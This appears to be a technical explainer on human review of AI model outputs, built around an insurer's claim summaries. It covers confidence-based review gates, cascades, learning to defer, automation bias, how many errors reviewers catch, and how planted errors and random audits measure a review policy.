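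| Agent | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Cases reviewed | Combined accuracy | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% |
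| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% |

GPT-5.4 needed more review than Sonnet 5, despite being 0.3 points more accurate, mainly because its confidence was a worse guide to which of its answers were wrong. If people had chosen cases at random, they would have had to review about 48% of cases to reach 81% with either agent. Using confidence to choose cases reduced review by about 19 points for Sonnet 5 and by less than half as much for GPT-5.4.

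Across all 16 agents, AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 and had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.12). With so few agents, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.4. Even if it were 0.4, accuracy would be a poor predictor of how well an agent ranks its own errors.

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were less evenly matched than the 0.3 points suggest. On the second half of the cases, the published results for each type of verdict imply that Sonnet 5 was right about 75% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 69%. This gap helps explain why Sonnet 5 also ended up with the higher combined accuracy, but it doesn't explain the difference in review, because the thresholds came from the first half.

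GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.5 on the first half and needed the least review of any agent. On the second half, its combined accuracy of 76.2% was just above the target, but it didn't qualify because its lower bound was 72.5%. Perfect review would have raised the lower bound to only about 73.6%, which still wouldn't have qualified. GLM-5.2 would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points, with 32.0% of cases reviewed.

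Agents that use only a few confidence values can need far more review than the target requires. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave just five distinct values, which left the team few thresholds to choose from. Only sending every case to a person reached 81% on the first half. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUROC of all 16 agents but needed nearly twice as much review as the equally accurate MiniMax-M3. Its next looser threshold fell short of 81%, and the one it had to use exceeded the 76% target by 11 points. An operator can reduce this excess review by reviewing a random share of the outputs with the same score, instead of all or none.

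The team repeated the procedure for 31 targets and 16 agents, which gave 496 policies. The safety margin raised the share that qualified from 46% to 95%. The loosest threshold that meets a target on one sample usually has a true accuracy close to that target, but a policy needs an estimated accuracy three or four points above the target to qualify on 375 new cases. A larger test sample would allow a smaller margin. The 95% is somewhat inflated because it includes policies that send every case to review, which meet any target up to 90% by assumption.

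### What if the reviewers are worse than assumed?

For both GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, the published figures imply that about 55% of the cases sent to review were already right. If 90% are right after review, reviewers must have corrected nearly four fifths of the errors, a share similar to that corrected by the insurer's staff. Chatrath and colleagues recalculated the review rates for better and worse reviewers. The columns for the two agents use the 76% target.

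| Share of reviewed cases that end correctly | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Average over all agents and targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | 38.9% |

The gap between the two agents shrinks from 9.6 points to 1.6 with perfect reviewers and grows to 27 with the worst reviewers in the table. A buyer should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy before comparing agents by how much review they need.

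Also, if reviewers end up right 90% of the time, no agent can reach a 95% target, because accepted answers were less than 90% right at every threshold.

The amount of review required also depends on the definition of success. The agents made a serious procedural mistake in 21.9% of runs, sometimes while reaching the right verdict. When the team counted these runs as failures, average review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%, and the gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 at the 76% target fell to about five points.

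The type of answer also helped decide which outputs to review. On the second half of the cases, "indeterminate" verdicts were right 49% of the time and definite ones 76%. Sending every indeterminate verdict to review lowered the average share of cases reviewed from 53.0% to 48.9%, although the team had expected it to waste reviewers' time. Stated confidence still helped rank errors within each type of verdict, so a policy that uses both signals should do better than one that uses either alone. The insurer could test whether claim type also helps.

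The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells human labelling and model evaluation, so the company benefits if customers conclude they need both. Several also helped build the benchmark. The study covers one workflow, and its main comparison is a single pair of agents that the team picked to illustrate its argument. However, the team fixed that pair and all the thresholds before looking at the second half of the cases, and reported the result on indeterminate verdicts even though they had expected otherwise.

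### Spending a fixed review budget

Many organisations have a fixed number of reviewers and must choose which outputs they read. Suppose the insurer's staff can review 1,000 summaries a month. If they read the 1,000 most likely to be wrong, those summaries will contain about 340 of the 800 errors, and the staff will correct about 272.

Ranking by probability of error works best if all errors cost the same, staff correct every kind of error equally often and all reviews take equally long. If not, the insurer should rank summaries by

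review value = probability of error × loss if the error goes into use × chance that review corrects it / cost of the review

This is Chow's rule rearranged. A review is worth its cost if the value is above 1. With a limited budget, staff start at the top of the list and stop when the money runs out. If the value is still above 1 at that point, the budget is too small. The 1,000th summary has about a 20% probability of being wrong, so at the earlier costs of $50 per error and $2 per review, reviewing it saves about $8 on average after the cost of the review. Reviewing the next one would save almost as much, so the insurer should pay for more reviews.

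The next table compares four invented summaries, with the cost of a review measured in minutes.

| Reason for doubt | Probability of error | Loss if wrong | Chance of correction | Minutes | Expected saving | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear who was at fault | 40% | $50 | 30% | 10 | $6.00 | $0.60 |
| Repair total doesn't match invoices | 25% | $50 | 95% | 2 | $11.88 | $5.94 |
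| Long medical report | 15% | $500 | 60% | 30 | $45.00 | $1.50 |
| Policy may have lapsed | 5% | $500 | 90% | 3 | $22.50 | $7.50 |

The possibly lapsed policy is the least likely item to be wrong, but checking it saves the most money per minute. A reviewer with 12 minutes who goes by probability of error would check the first two summaries and save $17.88 on average. Checking the possibly lapsed policy and the repair total instead would save $34.38 in five minutes.

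Ranking summaries by saving per minute isn't always optimal, because the next summary on the list may take longer than the time left. This hardly matters when each review uses only a small part of the total review time.

### Does ranking by review value work?

The evidence for this ranking comes from an artificial test. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used questions about financial tables and claims from scientific papers to create 720 answers, half of them wrong. They introduced five kinds of error: wrong numbers, reversed directions (such as "rose" for "fell"), unsupported additions, overstated scope and wrong conclusions. They compared ranking by risk of error with ranking by risk × chance of repair × severity, assuming that every review takes the same effort.

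With a budget of 20%, or 144 reviews, the results were:

| Measure | Ranking by risk | Ranking by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers not reviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers still exposed after repair | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Wrong answers not reviewed, weighted by severity | 54.9% | 66.8% |

The budget of 144 reviews could cover at most 40% of the 360 errors, and both rankings came close to that limit. But most of the reviews under the risk ranking went to errors that the benchmark treated as impossible to repair. That ranking led to about 43 repairs, compared with about 102 for the review-value ranking. Random review would have left 91.1% of errors exposed, so ranking by risk was only slightly better than chance on this measure.

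The review-value ranking left more of the serious errors unreviewed, even though its formula included severity. A wrong number had a severity of 1 and a repair score of 1.00, for a product of 1.00. A wrong conclusion had a severity of 3 but a repair score of 0.20, for a product of 0.60. The ranking therefore put wrong numbers first and left every overstated claim unreviewed. An insurer that can't tolerate a certain kind of error should review all suspected cases of it before ranking the rest.

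The test used synthetic errors, and no person repaired them. Park and colleagues ranked errors using a repair score assigned to each kind, then applied separate rules to decide which errors counted as repaired. Wrong numbers and reversed directions always counted as repaired, while wrong conclusions and overstated scope never did. Both the scores and the rules depend on the kind of error, so the finding that ranking by repair score leads to more repairs is largely built into the test. When the team raised both components of the repair score by 0.2, this ranking lost its advantage, leaving 88.8% of errors exposed compared with 88.1% for the risk ranking.

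The advantage persisted when errors were rarer. With 5% of answers wrong, the share still exposed after repair fell from 63.2% to 55.1%, and with 10% wrong, it fell from 65.1% to 54.1%. The insurer's error rate of 8% lies between these two error rates.

A reviewer who spots an error and blocks the answer without correcting it also gets no credit in the benchmark. The insurer's staff could withhold a bad summary and read the claim file instead, which would prevent most of the loss. The insurer should therefore replace the chance of correction in the formula with the chance that a review stops the error from doing harm, which it has to estimate from its own reviews.

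### Trying a stronger model before a person

A cascade sends uncertain outputs to a stronger model first and to a person only if that model is uncertain too. It saves reviewers' time, but it can let more errors through if both models fail on the same inputs.

Suppose the insurer pays $0.10 per summary to have a stronger model rewrite the 3,000 summaries that its gate flags. A second gate accepts half of the rewritten summaries, and staff review the other 1,500. The table compares a stronger model that fixes many of the original 590 errors with one that repeats most of them. The costs cover rewriting, reviews at $2 each and errors at $50 each.

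| Case | Wrong after rewriting | Wrong among 1,500 accepted | Missed by staff | Errors in use | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second model, staff review all 3,000 | – | – | 118 | 118 | $11,900 |
| Second model fixes many errors | 400 | 60 | 68 | 128 | $9,700 |
| Second model repeats most errors | 550 | 200 | 70 | 270 | $16,800 |

The helpful model halves the number of reviews and adds ten errors, which is worthwhile at these costs. The other saves as many reviews but more than doubles the errors. The insurer can tell which kind it has by having people label the second model's answers on flagged summaries.

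Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, choose the thresholds for such a cascade by minimising

share of outputs wrong and accepted + λ₁ × average computing cost + λ₂ × share sent to a person

Here λ₂ is the cost of a referral as a fraction of the cost of an error. The paper sets it to 0.1, while the insurer's costs give 2/50 = 0.04. The formula treats human reviewers as always right, so an operator whose reviewers make mistakes should add the errors those reviewers miss.

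They also compared ways of deciding when to call the larger model, mainly using Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Having the larger model judge the smaller one's answer takes much less computation than having it write a new one. The study measured the accuracy gained per unit of extra computation and used the gain from switching from the small model to the large one as the baseline. With the larger model as judge, the gain was 118% higher than the baseline on easy school science questions and 38% higher on harder ones. On two sets of medical questions, the differences were +6% and −4%, well within the margin of error. When the small model judged its own answers with a single check, the gain was no better than the baseline on any of the four sets.

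Fanconi and van der Schaar then simulated a system that adjusted its thresholds after each batch of referrals. Across 1,000 questions, the cascade had a lower total cost than either model alone on three of the four sets. The models were small, so the results are weak evidence of how much a cascade of current commercial models would save. But the weak medical results suggest that a cascade saves least on hard questions, which are also the ones an operator is likely to want people to review.

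### An e-commerce router

An experiment at Wayfair, an online furniture retailer, measured how often two models fail together. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that checks whether a product image can serve as the main picture in a listing. An image must satisfy 11 rules, such as having no added text and showing the product as the main focus. The two "models" were Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with reasoning off and with reasoning on, and the test set had 1,405 images.

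| Method | Accuracy | Images reviewed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 68.0% | None |
| Reasoning on | 69.3% | None |
| Router without human review | 69.5% | None |
| Perfect choice between the two | 79.1% | None |
| Simple confidence rule | 82.0% | 20.0% |
| Full router | 82.8% | 21.7% |

Even a perfect choice between the two answers would have been right on only 79.1% of images, because both answers were wrong on the other 20.9%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 10%. Models from different companies might do better.

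The router is a small model trained on 6,550 labelled images. It estimates the probability that each version is right and that both are wrong. It sends an image to a person if both versions are likely to fail or if neither is likely enough to be right. Otherwise it switches reasoning on only if the expected gain in accuracy is worth the extra cost.

Without human review, the router was barely more accurate than using reasoning on every image, so it had little success predicting which version would be right. It was better at finding images on which both would fail, which made up 51% of the images it sent to people, compared with 21% of all images. But it sent people only about 155 of the 294 joint failures (53%).

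The full router was 0.8 points more accurate than the simple rule, which sends an image to a person when neither version reports high confidence. This isn't convincing evidence of better routing, because the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely and the router sent an additional 1.7% of the images to people, whose decisions the study counts as correct. If half of those additional images would otherwise have been decided wrongly, they would account for the whole difference. The router had a clearer advantage in cost, cutting spending on reasoning by 66% compared with using reasoning every time, while the simple rule cut it by 55%.

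Under either method, about 22% of the unreviewed images were wrong, assuming the reviewed images were all correct. An operator with a strict limit on accepted errors would need to review far more than 20% of the images.

Lyu and colleagues found that the two versions failed together mostly on rules that call for judgment. In 17.4% of images, both misjudged whether the product was the main focus, but they never both failed on objective rules such as the ban on added text. People may also disagree about the subjective rules, so assuming that every human decision is correct is least realistic there. Clearer rules might reduce errors more cheaply than a stronger model would.

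### Learning to defer

A system can also predict how well a person would do on each output. This is called learning to defer. A gate based only on the model's confidence sends a person the outputs that the model is likely to get wrong, even if the person is just as likely to get them wrong. Learning to defer sends an output to a person if

probability of error if accepted − probability of error after review > cost of a review / loss per error

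Suppose a review costs $2 and an error costs the insurer $50. A review is then worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of error by more than 4 percentage points ($2/$50). If one summary has a 12% probability of being wrong and review would lower that to 2%, the ten-point reduction justifies the review. Another summary has a 30% probability of being wrong, but review would lower it only to 27% because the claim file is ambiguous. The insurer should send that one to a specialist or do without the summary.

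*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the idea to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. Some methods train the model and the deferral rule together. Others leave the model unchanged and learn only when to defer, which suits an insurer that uses a commercial model. Either way, the insurer needs examples that show whether the model was right and whether a person was right.

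Such examples are hard to collect from normal operation, because the insurer sees reviewers' decisions only for the summaries that its gate flags. Reviewers might do much better or worse on the others. The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* has the same problem, since it learns its rule from delayed feedback on the cases it referred. The insurer can collect the missing decisions by sending a small random sample of accepted summaries through ordinary review.

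### When reviewers have limited time

With several reviewers, the best assignment depends on how many outputs each can review. Suppose the insurer has 100 motor claims and 100 home claims to review, and two reviewers who can each read 100 claims. The senior reviewer would leave one error in the motor claims or four in the home claims. The junior reviewer would leave three errors in the motor claims or eight in the home claims.

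If the senior reviewer takes the motor claims, where she makes the fewest errors, the total is 1 + 8 = 9. If she takes the home claims, it's 4 + 3 = 7. Alves and colleagues' (2024) method for this kind of problem uses estimates of each expert's error rate to assign cases within individual workload limits.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* points out that the cost of a referral also changes with the length of the queue. A review that costs $2 on a quiet day costs more on a busy one, because it delays another claim or takes the place of another review.

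Suppose the insurer normally produces 500 summaries a day and its staff can review the 150 that the gate flags. On a day with 700 summaries, the gate flags 210, which is 60 too many. If staff skip the 60 least likely to be wrong, they leave about six errors unreviewed, four or five of which they would have corrected. Holding those summaries until the next day would avoid this, but the customers would have to wait.

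Skipping reviews also means accepting summaries that people would normally check, so an error bound from a test of the normal threshold no longer applies to that day's accepted summaries. An insurer that has promised a maximum error rate for accepted summaries should let the 60 summaries wait or bring in more reviewers. On quiet days, staff can also review summaries just above the threshold.

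## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

In most of the experiments below, people caught between half and three quarters of the errors, and some groups caught far fewer. The insurer's assumption that staff correct 80% is therefore optimistic. If they corrected only half of the 590 wrong summaries they review each month, 505 wrong summaries would go into use instead of 328, and the residual error rate would be about 5% instead of 3.3%.

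### Two rates that look alike

The insurer's staff correct 472 of the 590 wrong summaries they review, or 80%. Another 2,410 summaries were right to begin with, so 2,882 of the 3,000, or 96%, are right after review. Staff who approved every summary without reading it would still end up with 80% right, so the share that is right after review doesn't alone show how many errors staff catch. Chatrath and colleagues assume that 90% of reviewed cases end correctly. For the insurer's mix of summaries, that would mean staff correct only 49% of the errors.

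Reviewers can also make right outputs wrong. If *e* is the error rate before review, *c* the share of errors that reviewers correct and *i* the share of right outputs that they spoil, then

error rate after review = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *i*

If staff correct 80% of errors (*c*) and spoil 1% of right summaries (*i*), they would add 24 errors to the 118 they miss, and 4.7% of reviewed summaries would be wrong instead of 3.9%. Review adds more errors than it corrects when the error rate *e* is below *i* / (*c* + *i*), which is 1.2% here. If staff spoiled 5% of right summaries, the break-even point would be 5.9%. Reviewing the 7,000 accepted summaries, of which 3% are wrong, would then correct 168 errors and introduce about 340.

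Planners often have to guess these rates. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the use of AI to flag errors in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. It assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that the AI flags. If they correct 60% instead, 17 jurisdictions reach the target error rate by reviewing only flagged cases, and 24 reach it by adding ordinary review of the rest. In the combined approach, it matters more when reviewers fail to correct an error than when the AI fails to flag one, because flagged cases get no ordinary review afterwards. The insurer's policy has the same weakness, since nobody checks a flagged summary again after staff approve it.

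### What people missed in experiments

The largest failures to catch errors were in reading mammograms. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

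| Experience of radiologist | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had to choose a category on a graded scale, and they got about a fifth of the mammograms wrong even when the suggestion was right. Staff who check a date against a police report have a clearer task and may do better.

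Physicians do less badly with a chatbot's diagnoses, at least when consulting it is optional. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

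Physicians with sound recommendations chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, and those with flawed ones in 76.1%. After adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points (95% interval 10.0 to 26.6). These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the group with flawed advice was right in only about 54% to 62% of the cases with a planted error. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how physicians would have done alone. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the level without AI.

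Checking a document against its source is closer to the insurer's task. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to their audit of AI scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collect published figures for how many omissions people detect. In one study, clinicians with the source document alongside found 50.4% of omissions, which they consider an optimistic upper bound. In another, twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports and caught 61.8% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. This task is easier because a sentence with a missing word often looks wrong by itself. With a spread that wide, the insurer's residual error rate could depend heavily on who is on shift.

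Office work shows the same pattern. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen to look ordinary but be just beyond the model's abilities. Consultants who had the model finished faster than those who didn't, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. One likely cause is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their own judgement towards it. The best evidence comes from a study by Xu and colleagues in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that people deferred more to the AI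 when they saw its answer before forming their own. Physicians did so too, especially when the AI's answer came with a written explanation.

Fluent writing makes this worse for some readers but not others. In the same study, written explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI argued convincingly for a wrong answer, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. Dratsch's radiologists showed the bias after seeing only a suggested category, so it doesn't require fluent writing. An insurer should therefore worry most about new staff, who can't yet check an explanation against their own knowledge.

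Time pressure is a plausible cause, but these experiments hardly test it. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the trial of 44 physicians, lists time constraints among the factors that can worsen automation bias, but both groups had the same 75 minutes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, which is consistent with people deferring to save effort.

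Lijo borrows a formula from the theory of search that shows how much time might matter. If an error is present and takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it in *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

If κ is five minutes, a reviewer catches about 55% of errors in four minutes and about 80% in eight. The reviewer then catches 80% of the remaining errors in each further eight minutes. The formula assumes that the reviewer searches steadily and can recognise an error on reaching it, so it doesn't account for errors the reviewer would miss however long they searched.

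A third cause is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues described it in visual search in 2005. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reproduced it with people labelling images. As targets became more common, people missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms. In one of the paper's studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10% of images contained one.

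People can show this pattern without becoming any less able to tell right from wrong. Suppose each summary gives a reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. The impressions follow normal distributions, with the averages for right and wrong summaries two standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally, would get these results:

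| Share of outputs that are wrong | Share of errors missed | Share of right outputs flagged | Missed errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 79 |
| 20% | 38% | 4.5% | 76 |
| 10% | 54% | 1.8% | 54 |
| 2% | 83% | 0.2% | 17 |

When errors are rare, a suspicious-looking summary is more likely to be correct, so the reviewer demands stronger evidence before flagging it. The threshold also depends on how bad the reviewer considers a missed error compared with a false alarm. If the reviewer treated a missed error as 25 times as bad, the share of errors missed at a 10% error rate would fall from 54% to about 7%, but the share of correct outputs flagged would rise to 31%.

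Taking a majority vote among several reviewers can increase the share of errors missed. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* found that groups usually missed fewer targets than individuals, but not when only 10% of images contained a target. If each reviewer independently misses 55% of errors, a majority vote of three misses 57% and a majority vote of seven misses 61%. Flagging an output whenever at least one of three reviewers objects would miss only 17%, but it would also produce more false alarms.

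### Does a better model make its reviewers worse?

A better model probably lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch, but this doesn't have to leave more errors in use. Suppose an improved model cuts the error rate among reviewed summaries from 20% to 10%. Staff who missed 20% of errors before would have to miss more than 40% for the insurer to end up with more errors in use. In the table above, the number of missed errors falls even though the share missed rises steeply.

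Lijo reaches a less favourable result by assuming that reviewers choose how long to check. They weigh their own time against the cost of an error, and they know how often the model is wrong. The best checking time is then κ × ln(*q* / *q†*), where *q* is the model's error rate and *q†* is the rate below which checking isn't worthwhile:

*q†* = κ / (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing it)

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if nobody catches it, so *q†* is 0.85%.

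| Model's error rate | Checking time | Share of errors caught | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 8% | 11.2 minutes | 89% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

A better model saves these reviewers time, but the error rate after review stays the same until the model is good enough to use unchecked. The rate is exactly constant because of the formula assumed for finding errors. Under other assumptions, it rises or falls slightly as the model improves.

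More errors can get through review after a model improves if reviewers overestimate the improvement. Suppose the model's error rate falls from 20% to 8%, but reviewers believe it is 0.8%. They stop checking, and the error rate after review rises from 0.85% to 8%. Lijo tested the effect of overtrust on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs against company filings. When he told it that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

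The evidence about people reviewing text is indirect, because the prevalence results come from images and Lijo's results come from a machine. The consultants' results are consistent with overtrust, but as Lijo points out, people who knew the model's weaknesses might also have checked little if mistakes in an experiment had no consequences for them. An insurer that changes its model should measure its reviewers again instead of assuming the old 80% still applies.

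The gate also raises the error rate in the reviewers' queue from 8% to about 20%. If the insurer reviewed 63% of summaries to reach its 2% target, that rate would drop to about 12%. With errors rarer in the queue, staff might correct less than 80% of them, and the insurer would then miss the target.

### Measuring one's own reviewers

The insurer can plant known errors in correct summaries, mix those summaries into the normal queue and count how many of the errors staff find. If staff find 40 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 89%. If they find 160 of 200, the estimate is the same but the interval narrows to 74–85%. Software then has to restore the original summaries so that no planted error goes into use.

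Planted errors can give a misleading catch rate because they may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own. Omissions are especially hard to plant. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove a fact completely from a clinical note, and their checks rejected 44% of the attempts, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. One of their automated checkers flagged 24.6% of notes with a planted omission but 51.7% of real notes with a verified one. Among notes without a known omission, it also flagged more of the real ones, 22.4% compared with 2.7% in the planted set. Human reviewers may respond differently from the checker, but the insurer would do better to reuse real errors from earlier audits than to invent them.

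Too many planted errors also make reviewers more alert. Half the cases in the trial of 44 physicians contained a planted error. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), 24 people judged 15 answers from GPT-5, seven of which contained planted errors. Because of the low-prevalence effect, such tests are likely to overstate how many errors reviewers catch when only one output in ten is wrong. Planting 50 errors among the insurer's 3,000 reviewed summaries would raise the share of wrong ones only from 20% to 21%. Staff who recognise a test may still read more carefully than usual.

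Blind second review uses the model's real errors. A second person checks a random sample of the same original summaries without seeing what the first reviewer changed, and a third settles disagreements. Errors that both reviewers miss aren't counted, so the first reviewer's catch rate looks too high. Suppose 100 summaries in the sample are wrong, each reviewer catches 70, and both catch the same 55. Together they find 85, so the first reviewer appears to have caught 70 of 85, or 82%. Another estimate uses only the 70 wrong summaries the second reviewer caught. The first reviewer also caught 55 of those, or 79%. This estimate would be accurate if the reviewers' misses were independent, but the true rate is 70%. A slower expert review of some summaries that both approved would reveal part of the difference.

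The sample must be random to measure the catch rate. To correct errors, the insurer can instead send a second reviewer the summaries where the first is most likely to have made a mistake. *Improving Vulnerability Inspection Efficiency Using Active Learning* (2018) simulated people inspecting software files for security flaws. When the simulated inspectors recognised only half the flaws, the share of flaws eventually found dropped from 96% to 48%. A method that selected half of the inspected files for rechecking caught 96% of the inspectors' mistakes. Real reviewers' mistakes may be harder to predict than simulated ones.

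Time logs cost almost nothing, but they measure how long reviewers spend, not how many errors they catch. Someone who approves a summary of a 40-page file in ten seconds can't have checked it. A long review may mean careful checking, a difficult file or an interruption. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies to patients' messages. In that study, access to AI drafts increased the time physicians spent reading, left the time they spent replying unchanged and made their replies longer. These figures don't show whether the physicians caught the drafts' mistakes. The insurer can use time logs to find rushed reviews, then check a sample of them.

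### What helps reviewers

The order effect in Xu and colleagues' study suggests that reviewers should give their own answer before they see the model's. A diagnosis requires one judgement, but writing a full summary first would remove most of the benefit of using a model. The insurer's staff could instead note the accident date, the policy's status and the people involved from the claim file, then compare the draft with their notes. The notes would also help them check for omissions. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in a consultation and then look for each one in the note. This method found more omissions than the best of their ordinary AI judges, which detected 8.3% and had a higher false-alarm rate. The result doesn't show whether a list would help people as much.

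A randomised trial supports marking doubtful outputs. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic light for each recommendation, which the team based on ratings by three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the gain could be small. Because the physicians saw the benchmark accuracy and the individual ratings together, the trial can't show which one helped.

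Marking suspected errors can also make reviewers less careful with whatever is unmarked. If the insurer highlights 60% of errors, and staff correct 95% of the highlighted ones but only 50% of the others, they would correct 77% overall, less than the original 80%. The three models that set a traffic light may also make the same errors as the model they rate, and a green light on a wrong output could do more harm than no light.

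Showing reviewers the source passage should help because it makes checking quicker. In Lijo's model, halving the time needed to find an error halves the error rate after review, as long as checking is worthwhile at all. This is a prediction about people that his experiment didn't test. Showing the passage is less likely to help with omissions, since the clinicians who missed about half of them had the source document next to them.

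*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations, as they did for Xu and colleagues' laypeople. Training isn't enough by itself, since the 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of it, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped. Experience didn't fully protect Dratsch's radiologists. In an older study that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted an automated heart-trace reading with a wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases.

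The insurer can test an aid by using it in a random half of its reviews and planting the same kinds of error in both halves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80%, it needs about 290 planted errors in each half. If it plants 50 errors a month in total, the test would take nearly a year, so it should test only the one or two aids that seem most promising.

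## How does an operator know that the policy still works?

An operator has to keep checking a random sample of the outputs that its gate accepts, because errors in those outputs otherwise go unnoticed. If the insurer audits 300 of its 7,000 accepted summaries each month, it will usually notice within a month if their error rate doubles from 3% to 6%, but it will often miss a rise to 4%. When an audit suggests that the error rate has risen, the insurer has to find out whether the model, the claims or the judge changed.

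### Errors that nobody sees

Suppose the insurer checks only the summaries that its gate sends to staff, who normally find 472 errors a month. Then the gate gets worse and lets through 400 of the 800 wrong summaries instead of 210. The other 400 go to staff, who find 320. The number of wrong summaries in use has risen from 328 to 480, but the insurer sees only that staff are finding about a third fewer errors, which looks like an improvement.

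Checking mostly the cases that a test flags makes the test seem to catch more than it does. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a standard correction for it in 1983. Doctors mostly order biopsies after abnormal scans, so they seldom learn which patients with normal scans are ill. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those are ill. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five of those are ill. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. Applying each group's illness rate from the biopsies to the whole group gives about 67 ill patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans, so the corrected catch rate is 67 / 117,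 or 57%.

In machine learning, this is called the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a lender that wanted to automate its loan decisions. The lender had repayment records only for the loans its officers had approved, so it could check whether a stricter system would have been right to refuse some of those loans. It couldn't check whether a more generous system would have been right to approve loans the officers had refused.

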